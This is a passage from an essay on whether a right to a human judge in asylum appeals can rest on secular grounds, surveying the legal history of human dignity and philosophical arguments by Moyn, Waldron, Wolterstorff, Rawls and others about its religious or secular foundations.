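Countries can also agree on a rule for different reasons. France wanted to protect citizens from government files, Italian judges wanted someone to be responsible, and China may want judges it can supervise. A Chinese official and an Italian liberal might share only the conclusion, which would not be enough for public reason.

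Legislatures often make a rule binding without giving a good reason why it should be. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart 2026) collects American laws that give human beings a role whether or not a machine could fill it. Freight trains must carry a crew of two, though European countries manage with one. Rhode Island requires grocery shops to staff one checkout for every three self-service ones, but nobody infers that a customer who pays at a machine has suffered an injustice. Seven states have recently required human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement. These decisions seem much closer to an asylum appeal, because a refusal can leave someone without treatment. The grocery customer and the patient differ in what each has at stake, and we can't learn that from the fact that both rules are law.

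Another reason to be careful about citing legal authorities is that many of them are judges writing about whether judges should be replaced. The Ljubljana Statement and the Chinese opinion are examples. So are the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which the Quebec Superior Court quotes and which forbid judges to delegate decisions to a computer program, however capable. Judges know more than most people about what judging involves, so their view deserves weight, but they also have an interest in the answer, as any profession would.

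A legislature can repeal what it enacts. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general restriction now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. In other cases, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it tells the person, lets her comment and contest the result, and provides human intervention when she asks for it. In Brazil, lawmakers removed the words that entitled people to have a human review an automated decision, and Ragone reports that a bill now before the lower house would clarify the matter. A constitutional basis like the one the Lazio court found makes repeal harder, but judges can reinterpret a constitution and parliaments can amend it.

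Suppose Italy's parliament repealed Article 15 the night before the woman's appeal, and the courts upheld the repeal. A machine could then lawfully refuse her appeal. If only the statute entitled her to a human judge, she would lose only a legal right. But if she is wronged by a refusal that nobody answers for, as Tasioulas and Susienka suggest, the repeal would remove her remedy but not the wrong. Anyone who holds this view needs a reason for it that does not depend on what parliament enacts.

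## Human dignity in law and its religious history

Treaties and constitutions treat human dignity as something people have before anyone makes a law, so it seems to be the kind of reason that no parliament can repeal. One version of the hidden-premise objection holds that because lawyers took the idea of dignity from Christian thought, secular law still depends on Christian belief whenever it appeals to dignity.

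### God and nature in Article 1

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. Under its first article, all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights". In October, the draft of that article also described them as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and Brazil wanted to add that God had created them in his image and likeness.

The United Nations (1948) record of the debate on 7 October shows that Belgium's Count Carton de Wiart feared "by nature" would start long philosophical arguments and found Brazil's wording particularly delicate. He proposed deleting "by nature", hoping everyone could accept what remained. P. C. Chang, a Chinese philosopher and diplomat, supported the deletion because he thought a declaration for the whole world should not raise theological questions. He reminded the committee that a large part of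 humanity was Chinese and had different traditions from the Christian West. He said Chinese ethics attached great importance to good manners, but he would not ask the committee to mention them, and he hoped others would show similar restraint.

Brazil withdrew its amendment but reserved the right to raise the matter again, according to the UN minutes quoted in National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights*. The committee then deleted "by nature", with only four votes against. Columbia University's *Article 1* explains that Chang next tried to remove the whole clause about reason and conscience. Charles Malik, the Lebanese philosopher who chaired the committee, wanted the article to state what distinguishes human beings from animals, and the clause stayed in.

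The deletion was only partly a victory for secularism, because believers had their own objection to the phrase. Cuba's delegate disliked any suggestion that human reason came from nature rather than God. Chang himself said that believers could still find the idea of God in the text. In Article 1, the drafters left the source of dignity open but kept a claim about what human beings are like.

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described this kind of agreement in his introduction to a UNESCO book on human rights. Someone at a meeting was amazed that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. Those people replied that they did agree, but "on condition that no one asks us why".

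This kind of agreement works well for rights that are already on the list. The Declaration includes a right to seek asylum and a right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, but in 1948 nobody needed to add that the tribunal must be human. To decide whether a machine would satisfy the right to a hearing, we have to ask what hearings are for, and people who agree only on the list may give different answers.

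### A mere object of the state

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, mentions responsibility before God in its preamble. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable and requires all state authority to respect and protect it. Another article bars parliament from abolishing this principle, even by constitutional amendment. Theodor Heuss, a liberal who helped draft the Basic Law and became the country's first president, called dignity an "uninterpreted thesis", which believers and unbelievers could each understand in their own way.

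Judges needed a more definite test and found it in the work of the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig. In the 1950s he wrote that the state violates dignity when it degrades an actual human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. His formula turns irreplaceability of worth into a legal test. It echoes Kant, but Dürig was a Catholic who drew on Christian ideas about the person, so both the secular and the religious side in the dispute over dignity's origins can claim him.

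The best-known application of the formula concerns hijacked aircraft. In January 2003 an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a small plane and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank unless he could telephone the United States. He landed after making the call. Two years later, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act in response to this incident and also to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act allowed the defence minister to have a plane shot down if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Six people who often flew challenged the law.

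The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Suppose a hijacked plane with 100 passengers is heading for a stadium holding 50,000 people. The hijackers already treat the passengers as objects, because the passengers can no longer control what happens to them. The judges held that the state would also treat them as objects if it shot down the plane, because it would be killing them as a means of saving others.

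The judges rejected several arguments for letting the state shoot down the plane. They held that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains, even if the passengers would die within minutes anyway, and added that nobody on the ground could be sure they would. They called it a "preposterous fiction" that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane. They accepted that the state must also protect the people in the stadium, but only by means the constitution allows, so the court never weighed the 50,000 lives against the 100. If only the hijackers were on board, dignity would not prevent the state from firing, because holding people responsible for their own choices treats them as conscious subjects.

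The judges left open whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime, and whether people might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself. The law would have failed even without the argument from dignity, because the Basic Law did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief.

The argument that a machine's ruling turns the asylum seeker into a mere object, in Dürig's language, is weaker under the court's full test, which is whether the state calls into question someone's "quality as a conscious subject or their status as a legal subject". The same court had observed in 1970 that people are often mere objects of the law, in that they must submit to it whatever their interests. The woman can give evidence to an AI tribunal, dispute the case against her and appeal, whereas the passengers could do nothing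 to influence the minister's decision. Scoring her without letting her reply would come much closer to violating her dignity, whether a machine or an official did it.

The court's refusal to weigh lives does not settle the choice between human judges who wrongly reject 100 appellants and a machine that wrongly rejects 10. The court forbade the state to kill some people to save others, but it left the state wide discretion in how to protect life. A government that chooses the more accurate tribunal isn't sacrificing anyone in the way the court condemned. Some of the 10 people the machine wrongly rejects might have won before a human judge, but nobody has singled them out to suffer for the others.

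The German judges explained dignity in secular terms, saying that the framers of the Basic Law thought it was "in the nature of human beings" to be free to shape their own lives. The UN committee had deleted its reference to nature to avoid a dispute over such claims. The German court needed more than an uninterpreted thesis because it had to decide a case.

### Ireland in 1937

In *The secret history of constitutional dignity*, the historian Moyn (2014) argues against most of the usual explanation for why dignity appears in the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration and the Basic Law, which is that horror at the Holocaust led the world to adopt Kant's idea of human worth. There were no notable Kantians among the West German drafters of the Basic Law, and the drafters were not yet concerned with the murder of the Jews. The revolutionaries of 1776 and 1789 had also declared rights without basing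 them on dignity.

Moyn traces constitutional dignity to Ireland's 1937 constitution, which begins in the name of the Holy Trinity and promises to assure "the dignity and freedom of the individual". As Commonweal notes, it also banned divorce. Moyn calls this approach "religious constitutionalism". It appealed to people who rejected the secular liberal state but did not want a wholly religious order. Christian Democratic parties continued it after the Second World War, and for a long time the only Western European countries with dignity in their constitutions were those that had taken this approach.

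If Moyn is right, the religious critic has good evidence about how dignity entered constitutions. But Catholics had themselves borrowed the language of rights, which secular revolutionaries had made famous. The New Rambler's *Did the Christians Ruin Rights?* summarises Moyn's view that the Church had always resisted this language until Popes Pius XI and Pius XII, influenced by Maritain, adopted it. If borrowing an idea creates a lasting dependence on its source, Catholic teaching on human rights must still depend on the French Revolution, which few Catholics would accept.

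*Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (McCrudden, 2008) begins its history of dignity in Rome, where the word usually referred to the status of an office or rank. But Cicero, writing before Christianity, also used it for the worth that sets all human beings above animals. In 1848 French republicans abolished slavery as "an affront to human dignity", and the labour movement demanded dignity for workers. Germany's 1919 constitution required economic life to secure for everyone an existence worthy of human beings.

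Moyn can reply that none of this made individual dignity the leading principle of a constitution. That may be true, but the historical objection depends on the stronger claim that lawyers could have got the idea only from Christianity.

### A high rank for everyone

Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, instead traces human dignity in law to social rank. Kings, bishops and nobles once had "dignities", ranks that entitled them to deference. Waldron thinks modern law kept the idea of high rank and extended it to everyone, as if every man were a duke and every woman a queen. For example, an army might once have treated a captured knight with courtesy and slaughtered ordinary soldiers, but the Geneva Conventions now forbid humiliating treatment of any prisoner.

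Waldron distinguishes dignity as rank from Kant's idea of dignity as worth beyond price. We protect or treasure something of great worth, but we respect and defer to someone of high rank. He admires the Aviation Security Act judgment and thinks it may be right, though he finds that it leaves behind many familiar connotations of dignity.

Waldron's account could help the secular case because he denies that legal dignity has to rest on a matching moral belief. He uses Hannah Arendt's description of ancient Athens, where freeborn male citizens treated one another as political equals because this made a certain kind of community possible, not because they believed they were equal by nature. He suggests that the law might similarly have a good reason to give everyone a high rank without assuming that everyone already has that rank in morality.

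Athens is an awkward model for the asylum seeker's case, though, because the city gave no such equality to women, slaves or foreigners, and she is both a woman and a foreigner. If citizens grant one another a rank for the sake of their life together, they need a further reason to grant it to her. Waldron's own account includes every human being, but the Athenian comparison doesn't explain why. He also sees a link with religion, since the belief that everyone is made in God's image gives all human beings a single rank above the animals.

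In a review excerpted by History News Network as *Dignity's Due*, Moyn objects to Waldron's history. Moyn argues that for most of modern history dignity raised some people above others, and that after the Second World War mainly conservative and Catholic thinkers built philosophies on it, until liberals recently joined them. This criticism is fair if Waldron means that constitutions came to include the word because high status had slowly spread to more people. But Waldron could still be right about the word's present role in law even if Moyn is right about how it entered constitutions.

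Levelling up could support a right to a human judge only if judgment by a fellow human being is a privilege worth extending to everyone, which still has to be shown. British nobles had a similar privilege until 1948, because the House of Lords tried any peer accused of a serious crime, which gave them judges of their own rank. But Waldron accepts that some noble privileges should not be extended to everyone, such as a lord's supposed right to sleep with his tenants' brides.

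### How courts use the word

McCrudden finds basic agreement that human dignity means every human being has an inherent worth which others, including the state, must respect. He finds little agreement about what dignity requires, even among courts in the same country. American judges have used it to strike down restrictions on abortion, and South African judges have used it to strike down laws against sodomy. In France it justified a ban on dwarf-throwing, a nightclub entertainment. Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by letting customers throw him, complained that losing his job was the real injury to his dignity. He lost in the French courts, and again in 2002 before the UN's Human Rights Committee.

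McCrudden concludes that dignity gives judges more discretion, which is part of its appeal to them. He still thinks the concept is useful to courts in interpreting rights. Disagreement about hard cases also doesn't leave dignity without a core meaning, since people who disagree about dwarf-throwing can agree that slavery is wrong.

The disagreement matters if the asylum seeker distrusts human judges and asks for the machine. She may waive a human decision if dignity protects her own choices, but not if it sets a standard that nobody can waive, as the French courts held against Wackenheim. A court can't choose between these views using only the core meaning of dignity.

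In *Dignity and The Judge*, Movsesian (2026) reviews Andrea Pin's book on dignity rulings by the highest courts of Canada, Colombia, Egypt, Israel and the European Union. Pin argues that communal and religious ideas of dignity still influence judges who do not mention them. Movsesian reads the same cases differently and finds that judges overwhelmingly use a secular idea based on individual autonomy, though the EU's court is more divided. Even Egypt's constitutional court, which formally invokes Islamic law, often decides cases by a Western-leaning idea of rights. Movsesian suspects that the judges think alike because they had similar legal educations. If so, the secular idea of dignity also spread partly through upbringing, which doesn't show whether it is justified.

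*Aligned in Human Dignity?* (2025) finds that the EU's digital laws mirror Christian ideas about human beings. For example, the AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. The article compares this ban with Pope Francis's caution about judging people on their past behaviour, and takes both to mean that a person is always more than the data about them. It claims only a parallel, not that the Pope influenced the legislators.

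A parallel between Christian teaching and a law cannot show that the law depends on Christianity, because people can reach the same rule from different beliefs. For example, the EU AI Act bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Its preamble links this ban to the presumption of innocence, which secular lawyers can defend without a theory of the soul.

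The article also argues that human oversight "can hardly be justified on a practical basis", since machines can often consider more data. It therefore bases the requirement on dignity, reasoning that only another person can take in the whole reality of a human being. But the GDPR's recital gives practical reasons, including the prevention of errors. An official who decides from a file also has only data. The argument works better for a judge who meets the appellant, if meeting her tells him something that no record could.

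### From origin to justification

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan believed that a goddess revealed formulas to him in dreams. Other mathematicians later proved many of his formulas and found that a few were wrong. An atheist can use the proven ones because the proofs do not depend on the goddess. Rejecting a formula because of the dream, or insisting that its users must believe in her, would be an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true or justified.

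The origin of a belief sometimes matters. Suppose a man thinks his train leaves at nine only because he read it in a timetable, then notices the timetable is last year's. The train may still leave at nine, but he no longer has a good reason to think so. Similarly, suppose an atheist believes in equal human worth only because her society does, then learns that her society got the belief from a revelation she considers false. She ought to look for another reason. But if she already has one, such as an argument about what people owe one another, the history does not weaken it.

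A believer may conclude from dignity's Christian history that secular people need Christianity, while a hostile atheist may conclude that they should give up the idea of dignity. Both assume that nothing besides Christianity can support dignity, which historical evidence alone cannot establish. Whether secular premises can support it is a question for philosophical argument.

Moyn himself accepts that a concept can outgrow its origins, though he warns that nobody can be sure it will. In Ireland, for example, voters removed the ban on divorce from the constitution in 1995, but the reference to dignity stayed. Some of the politics that had brought dignity into the constitution had lost influence, but Irish law could still protect the individual.

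Even if dignity had a purely Christian history, that would show where only one part of the case for human judges came from. The belief that God made everyone in his image is about each person's worth, and Christians did not always infer from it that a human being must decide. Medieval courts settled some difficult cases by ordeal. An accused person might have to carry a hot iron, and a few days later a priest inspected the burn to see whether it was healing cleanly. Christians thus tried to leave the verdict to God, though a priest still had to interpret the wound. In 1215 the Church forbade priests to take part, and English courts turned to juries.

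### What the secular state cannot guarantee

Writing about religion in the 1960s, the German constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a Catholic who later became a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, claimed that the free, secular state depends on premises it cannot itself guarantee. It needs citizens with enough moral conviction and common feeling to use their freedom decently, but it stops being free if it tries to force these convictions on them.

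Böckenförde was trying to persuade his fellow Catholics to accept the secular state when he wrote this, but people often quote it as if he had shown that democracy needs Christianity. In a 2009 interview he said that political and social movements could also strengthen people's public spirit.

His claim is about motive, namely that people might stop respecting one another's dignity if they lost certain beliefs or habits. It is separate from the claim that every sound argument for dignity needs a religious premise. Either claim could be true without the other. A sound secular argument might motivate nobody, and people might treat one another well because of a false religious belief. The warning in RealClearReligion that democracy will lose its moral structure if people forget its theological foundation is mainly about motive. Even if it came true, it would not show that the secular argument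 was invalid.

The case for human judges depends on their motives, which is still a serious problem because the law can't make a judge care about the person in front of him. If a society ran short of conscientious people, the right to a human decision would be worth much less, and machines would look more attractive.

Whether religion is needed to produce such people is an empirical question. The Nordic countries are among the least religious in the world, and they regularly rank near the top internationally for the rule of law. A believer can answer that their rule of law still depends on habits formed in their Lutheran past. That is possible, but hard to test unless the believer says how long those habits should last.

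Böckenförde also saw a danger among lawyers. In 2003, a new edition of the legal commentary that Dürig had helped write replaced his account of Article 1 with one by Matthias Herdegen. Herdegen's account left more room for weighing circumstances when deciding whether the state had violated someone's dignity. Böckenförde protested in a newspaper article titled "Human dignity was inviolable". Three years later, in the aircraft case, the Constitutional Court used Dürig's formula without appealing to God and refused to weigh the passengers' lives against those on the ground.

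## The objection that secular arguments borrow premises they cannot defend

Suppose historians proved that Athenian atheists had invented the idea of human dignity. A religious critic could still ask a modern atheist why every person has it. The hidden-premise objection would then concern what a secular writer can justify, whoever had the idea first. Applied to human judges, it runs as follows:

1. The case for a human judge assumes that every person has a worth that her judges must respect.
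2. Nobody is entitled to rely on a premise that she cannot justify.
3. Secular thinkers cannot justify the premise about worth.
4. So they are not entitled to conclude that a human being must decide.

The force of the objection depends on whether justifying a belief means explaining why it is true or only having a good reason to hold it. People had good reason to chew willow bark for pain long before any chemist could explain why it worked. If we had to explain what makes people matter before we could justifiably believe that they do, hardly anyone, religious or not, would ever have been entitled to the belief. But if a good reason is enough, the critic has to show that secular people lack one, which is much harder than showing that they lack an explanation.

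### Smuggled convictions

Smith (2010), in *The disenchantment of secular discourse*, accuses secular writers of smuggling. Smith, an American law professor, thinks that public debate is shallow because its rules keep out people's deepest moral convictions. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Nobody can settle serious moral questions without convictions about what ultimately matters.
2. Secular public debate excludes such convictions.
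3. Secular writers go on answering serious moral questions.
4. So they must be using the excluded convictions under cover of harmless words like "freedom" and "equality".

The Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff describes Smith's examples in a review, *Escaping the Cage of Secular Discourse*. One concerns the US Supreme Court, which has held that dying patients have a constitutional right to have life support withdrawn but not to a doctor's help with suicide. In both cases, doctor and patient expect death. The Court explained the difference by saying that a doctor who withdraws life support neither causes nor intends the death. Smith finds this untenable and suspects that the judges were really relying on the idea that nature should take its course. That idea makes sense if nature has purposes, as Aristotle and many Christians believed, but modern science describes nature without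 them.

Defenders of human judges could be doing something similar. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's juror thinks "there but for the grace of god", which is openly religious. A fair test is to restate the thought without the theology and see whether it still supports the conclusion. The juror's thought passes, because she can say that only luck kept her from being the one on trial. Susienka's premise that someone must bear the moral weight of a refusal is harder to test. A believer might hear in it the idea that judges will themselves be judged. But Susienka openly argues for the premise from what moral agents owe one another, so it isn't smuggled in, even if the argument fails.

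Wolterstorff agrees with much of Smith's book but will not extend the charge to human rights. Thinkers often cannot give a satisfactory account of something they have good reason to think is real. He writes that continuing to believe in it is "what one ought to do in that situation". This is a large concession from a critic of secular ethics, because it allows an atheist to believe in human worth before she can explain it.

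### Looking for a ground

The legal scholar Michael Perry does not accuse unbelievers of smuggling or of being bad people. Writing in Commonweal in 2006, he asks what would have to be true for human rights to bind us:

1. Every human being has an inherent dignity that we ought to respect.
2. Something must make this true.
3. Christianity has an answer, which is that each person is God's beloved child.
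4. The secular answers on offer fail.
5. So human rights probably have no plausible secular ground.

Perry tests the work of John Finnis, a Catholic who wants his moral theory not to depend on religion. Finnis argues that it is unreasonable to value my well-being above yours merely because it is mine. Perry replies that my well-being, or my child's, may be worth more to me, so harming you for its sake need not be irrational.

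That reply has some force against a private person but less against an asylum judge. If she refused an appeal because one fewer family in the district would help her own child get a school place, she would break the law she had sworn to apply. The rule of law requires officials to be impartial, whether or not anyone can prove that selfishness is irrational. Perry can then ask why a state should provide impartial judges for foreigners at all. He considers the selfish reason Warren Christopher gave in 1993 as US secretary of state, that a world of democracies would be safer. He is right to doubt that such reasons justify much, since sheltering one frightened woman does little for anyone else's safety.

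Wolterstorff (2009), in *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?*, gives a more careful version of the argument:

1. Human rights belong to everyone simply as human beings, because of a worth that all human beings share.
2. This worth must come from something that every human being has and no animal has, and it must place even the least able human being above every animal.
3. No secular account has found such a feature.
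4. So human rights have no adequate secular ground at present.

The appellant's family can illustrate Wolterstorff's reasoning. Kant's followers base human worth on the capacity to act for reasons, but some higher mammals seem to have that too. A secular thinker might ask for more, such as the capacity to form, follow and revise a plan of life. Chimpanzees lack this, but so does the grandmother with dementia. The thinker can include her by counting everyone who has ever had the capacity, and the baby by counting everyone who will develop it. But this still leaves out some people who have been severely impaired from birth. To include them, the thinker must base worth on merely belonging to a species whose healthy members develop the capacity. Wolterstorff finds this too feeble to give anyone much worth, and a chimpanzee that can reason a little seems to have something more impressive.

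He also considers basing worth on human nature itself, which nobody can lose. He objects that a BMW that will never run has a fine design, but he would rather have a working Ford. The comparison is unfair to the secular side because we judge cars by what they can do for us and will always exchange a worse one for a better one. Kant and Velleman deny that we should value persons this way, so they need not accept that a person who functions badly is worth less.

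Wolterstorff accepts that secular arguments can adequately ground the rights of anyone who can form and revise a plan of life. The appellant can, since she planned an escape and is asking a court to let her carry out the rest of the plan. So by his own account an atheist can defend her rights, and the gap in the secular argument concerns people like her mother. That gap matters because the tribunal must take the mother just as seriously. But it concerns whom the law protects and leaves open who should sit on the tribunal.

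### Waldron's doubt about equality

Waldron, in *God, Locke, and Equality*, raises a doubt about equality, the premise that human beings are fundamentally one another's equals.

His reasoning goes like this:

1. Most of our political morality depends on this premise.
2. A premise that carries so much needs a defence strong enough to withstand every temptation to rank people.
3. It is not enough to list characteristics that all human beings share, because someone must also show that they matter so much.
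4. Secular philosophers have hardly attempted this, whereas John Locke based equality on God's creation of human beings.
5. So it is unclear whether anyone can defend equality without religion.

Waldron says it does not follow that equality must have a religious basis. But his complaint that the basis of equality has been neglected is fair. Ronald Dworkin built a political theory on equal concern and respect but wrote almost nothing about why people deserve them. Utilitarians need Jeremy Bentham's maxim that everybody counts for one before they can add up happiness, so they cannot derive it from their theory.

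People have seriously denied equality. Waldron cites the Oxford philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who wrote in 1907 that the well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and Black people must give way so that a smaller number of white people could live a higher life. Rashdall was also an Anglican priest, and Locke himself made exceptions to equality, notably by giving husbands authority over their wives by default. Believers can therefore evade a religious premise of equality as easily as atheists can evade a secular one. This doesn't answer Waldron, though, because he is asking what justifies equality, not who lives up to it.

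Locke raised this objection in 1695 against people who thought that reason alone could establish such principles. He suspected that "many are beholden to revelation, who do not acknowledge it". Waldron later offered a secular defence of equality in *One Another's Equals*. Moyn, who regards equality as something people have made over time, suggests in Commonweal that the defence is so laborious that it almost pushes readers towards religion.

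### An office from God

These arguments are mostly about worth. The essay that RealClearReligion carried in November 2025 asks directly what makes human beings irreplaceable in law and governance. Its argument is roughly as follows:

1. Democracy's moral structure needs a stable basis for human dignity.
2. Modern accounts tie dignity to abilities such as thinking and self-awareness.
3. The Book of Genesis bases it on a status that does not depend on ability, and so provides the most stable basis.
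4. So democracy cannot sustain that structure if people forget its theological foundation.

The essay relies on a point of Hebrew grammar. It reads Genesis as saying that God made human beings *as* his image, not merely *in* it, so that they are his representatives and hold moral authority he has delegated to them. This reading gives human beings a role as well as a worth, and Kant's account of dignity lacked the role. An ambassador speaks for her country because her government appointed her, and a stranger can't take her place by knowing more about diplomacy. Likewise, no improvement in AI would give a machine the authority that God gave to people.

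But the baby has this status as fully as any judge does. Henry VI became king of England at nine months old, and other people had to govern for him. If status does not depend on ability, the tribunal still needs another test for who exercises authority, and believers still have to say whether the people who exercise it may hand the work to a machine. The legal rule against delegation suggests that they may not, but it makes an exception when whoever granted the power permits delegation. The New Testament describes the apostles casting lots to choose a successor to Judas. A believer will say that God settled the result, but the apostles still thought they could use their authority to let something other than human judgment make a grave decision.

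America Magazine's *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (2026) relies on the claim that God's action gives people "an origin and a destination that no machine or model shares". If that is true, machines and people differ profoundly. But a further argument is needed to show that this difference affects who should hear an asylum appeal.

### Responses that come before theory

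Several secular philosophers reject the demand for a ground, or try to meet it with less than their critics ask for. Harcourt thinks the demand wrongly puts theory before our responses to human beings. He takes an example from Cora Diamond's paper "Eating Meat and Eating People". If killing were the only thing wrong with eating people, there would be no objection to eating those who had already died. Nobody believes this, because we do not see human beings as food. We also give people names that tie them to their ancestors, and we treat their dead bodies with solemnity. Harcourt regards theories of human worth, including the doctrine of God's image, as later attempts to put such responses into words. He thinks we can have the responses without the theories, just as people can thrive on fresh air without knowing its chemical formula.

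This reply covers the baby and the grandmother without any theological premise, and it may also help explain the value of a hearing. Harcourt quotes the French philosopher Simone Weil's observation that nobody stands up or moves about in quite the same way alone as with a visitor in the room. A judge who has to refuse a woman sitting in front of him is in a different position from a system processing her file.

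The drawback is that Harcourt calls our specialness to one another "hard-wired", part of our biology as a species. That is itself an anthropological commitment, although scientists can at least investigate it. Suspicion of strangers may be hard-wired too, and the appellant is a stranger to whoever decides the appeal. Slaveholders named the people they enslaved and still sold them. Deciding which responses to trust therefore takes moral argument. Harcourt admits that hostile ideologies can weaken our recognition of one another, and where they have, reminding people how they ordinarily respond will no longer persuade them.

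### Rights without foundations

Raz, in *Human rights without foundations*, takes human rights to be limits on state sovereignty. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights Without Foundations* (2007) quotes his three steps for establishing one. First, a person has an interest that gives her a right. Second, under certain conditions, a state has a duty to respect or promote that interest. Third, the state cannot tell outsiders that its conduct is none of their business. If all three hold, the human right exists and has a rational justification. Raz says it lacks a foundation only because it depends on how international relations happen to work, and not on a fundamental moral concern.

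The political theorist Charles Beitz took a similar approach in *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009). He began with how governments and international bodies use human rights, which is to protect people's urgent interests against common threats and to justify outside concern when a state fails to protect them.

Neither account depends on finding the feature that Wolterstorff was looking for. But they give the appellant little support for claiming a right to a human judge. That right is probably not a human right in Raz's sense, because other countries would hardly have grounds to interfere with a state for running an accurate AI tribunal, though a constitution could still guarantee it. Beitz appeals to urgent interests, and a refugee's most urgent interest is in not being sent home to die, so the question is again how often human and AI judges make mistakes.

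In *Human Rights*, his critique of Raz and Rawls, Waldron objects that their approach distracts from the individual who holds the right and from the continuity between human rights and rights in national law. The objection is reasonable, because the appellant's complaint is about what the tribunal does to her, whatever other governments might do about it. Raz also starts from the claim that her interests count, and Perry asked why they do.

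### Agreement from different starting points

Rawls thought that citizens could share a political conception of justice without agreeing on its deepest basis. A Catholic might treat fellow citizens as equals because God created them, and a Kantian because they are rational. A third person might be sure that they are equals without having a theory of why. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus and distinguished it from a truce, which each side would abandon once it was strong enough to win.

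An overlapping consensus lets secular lawyers use the premise of free and equal citizens without first answering Waldron's question. *God, Locke and Equality*, a review, explains that because Rawls keeps both religious and secular philosophies out of political argument, Waldron must show that this exclusion is self-defeating because it leaves liberals without an adequate idea of equality. Smith and Wolterstorff both want to let religious reasons back into public debate, but Wolterstorff adds that the freedom to use them needs some qualification for judges. That seems right, since an atheist who loses in court should not have to accept the judge's theology to understand why.

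The reply has limits that matter for the appeal. Rawls's consensus includes only people who already accept something like equality, so it offers no argument against Rashdall. It also concerns only citizens, and the appellant is not a citizen. People who agree on equality may also disagree about whether judges must be human. A utilitarian who counts every appellant equally will prefer the machine that wrongly refuses 10 of them to the human judges who wrongly refuse 100.

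### Cruelty instead of dignity

In *Humanity without Dignity*, Sangiovanni rejects dignity as the basis of equality. He asks when and why it is wrong to treat others as inferior, and bases his answer on the wrongness of cruelty. Taraborrelli (2018) likens this to a Copernican revolution, because Sangiovanni puts the wrong of treating someone as inferior before any claim that people are equal. Karp (2018), in *Humanity Without Dignity*, explains that human rights then rest on each person's moral right not to be treated as inferior, which includes being dehumanised.

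People who disagree about God and Kant can usually still recognise humiliation. The approach also applies clearly to some AI tribunals. If a state kept human judges for its own citizens but gave asylum seekers a machine because it thought they mattered less, it would be treating them as inferiors, even if the machine made fewer mistakes. That complaint would no longer apply if ministers and citizens faced the same machine. Sangiovanni's premise therefore supports equal access to human judges better than it supports a rule that everyone must have a human judge.

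The definition of cruelty relies on a prior idea of what is wrong. Galeotti (2018) reports it as the "unauthorized and wrongful" use of people's vulnerability to attack their capacity to develop and maintain an integral sense of self. Smith found the same problem with the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who ended up explaining harming someone as wronging him. Sangiovanni also mentions a capacity, and the grandmother may no longer be able to maintain a sense of self, so Wolterstorff can raise his objection against him as well. *Two concerns about the rejection of social cruelty as the basis* (2020) argues that the account may also miss some wrongs. A clerk who carelessly loses the appellant's file might be an example, since he wrongs her without being cruel.

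### Moral truth without God

Dworkin and the philosopher Thomas Nagel held that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, and that this does not require God. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin argued that only moral reasons can support a moral claim. Someone who asks why torture is wrong can expect an answer about what it does to people. Dworkin thought that anyone who then asks what feature of the universe makes that answer correct is either asking for more moral reasons or not asking a clear question. Nagel argued in *The Last Word* (1997) that nobody can assess moral reasoning from entirely outside it.

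This gives Dworkin and Nagel an answer to one of Perry's most serious worries. The American philosopher Richard Rorty wrote that when torturers come for the innocent, we cannot tell the torturers that anything beyond their own society's practices condemns them. Perry finds this bleak, and asks what people would have left except their sentiments and preferences if they followed Rorty in giving up the search for a ground. Dworkin and Nagel can say that the torturers are wrong, and would be wrong even if everyone approved of them.

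Copan (2013), in *Grounding Human Rights*, replies that secular realists assume human worth when they should explain it. They do assume it, but whether that is a fault depends on whether anyone else can do better. A more practical problem is that many citizens doubt that such moral truths exist, so the state could not officially justify anything by Dworkin's theory. Realism also doesn't settle the asylum appeal. If there is a truth about whether respect requires a human judge, Dworkin would look for it by arguing about respect, as Susienka and her critics already do.

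### Why God's love or image would confer worth

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks a question that philosophers now usually put in terms of one God. Are good things good because God chooses them, or does he choose them because they are good? The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* discusses this question in response to Pope Leo's encyclical. The same question arises about human worth. If God loves people because they have worth, they already had it, and an atheist can appeal to whatever gave it to them. If they have worth only because God loves them, it seems he could have loved pebbles instead and left human beings worthless.

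Many believers call this a false choice because they hold that God and goodness are inseparable. *God's Love is Irrelevant to the Euthyphro Problem* (2019) discusses a prominent version of this reply, on which an essentially loving being's commands cannot be arbitrary because they come from his nature. The article denies that this solves the problem. The reply gives a reason to think that God would never command cruelty, but it does not explain why his love gives anybody worth. And if a believer may stop explaining at the claim that goodness is part of what God is, Dworkin may stop at the claim that wrongness is part of what torture is.

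The doctrine of God's image has a similar gap, since even a good portrait of a king does not share his rank. If the likeness to God consists in reason or moral choice, the grandmother may have lost it. Wolterstorff says in The Immanent Frame's *Secular accounts* (2009) that all existing image-of-God accounts share the problem he had found in secular ones. He therefore bases human worth on God's love, which he takes to be permanent and equal for everyone.

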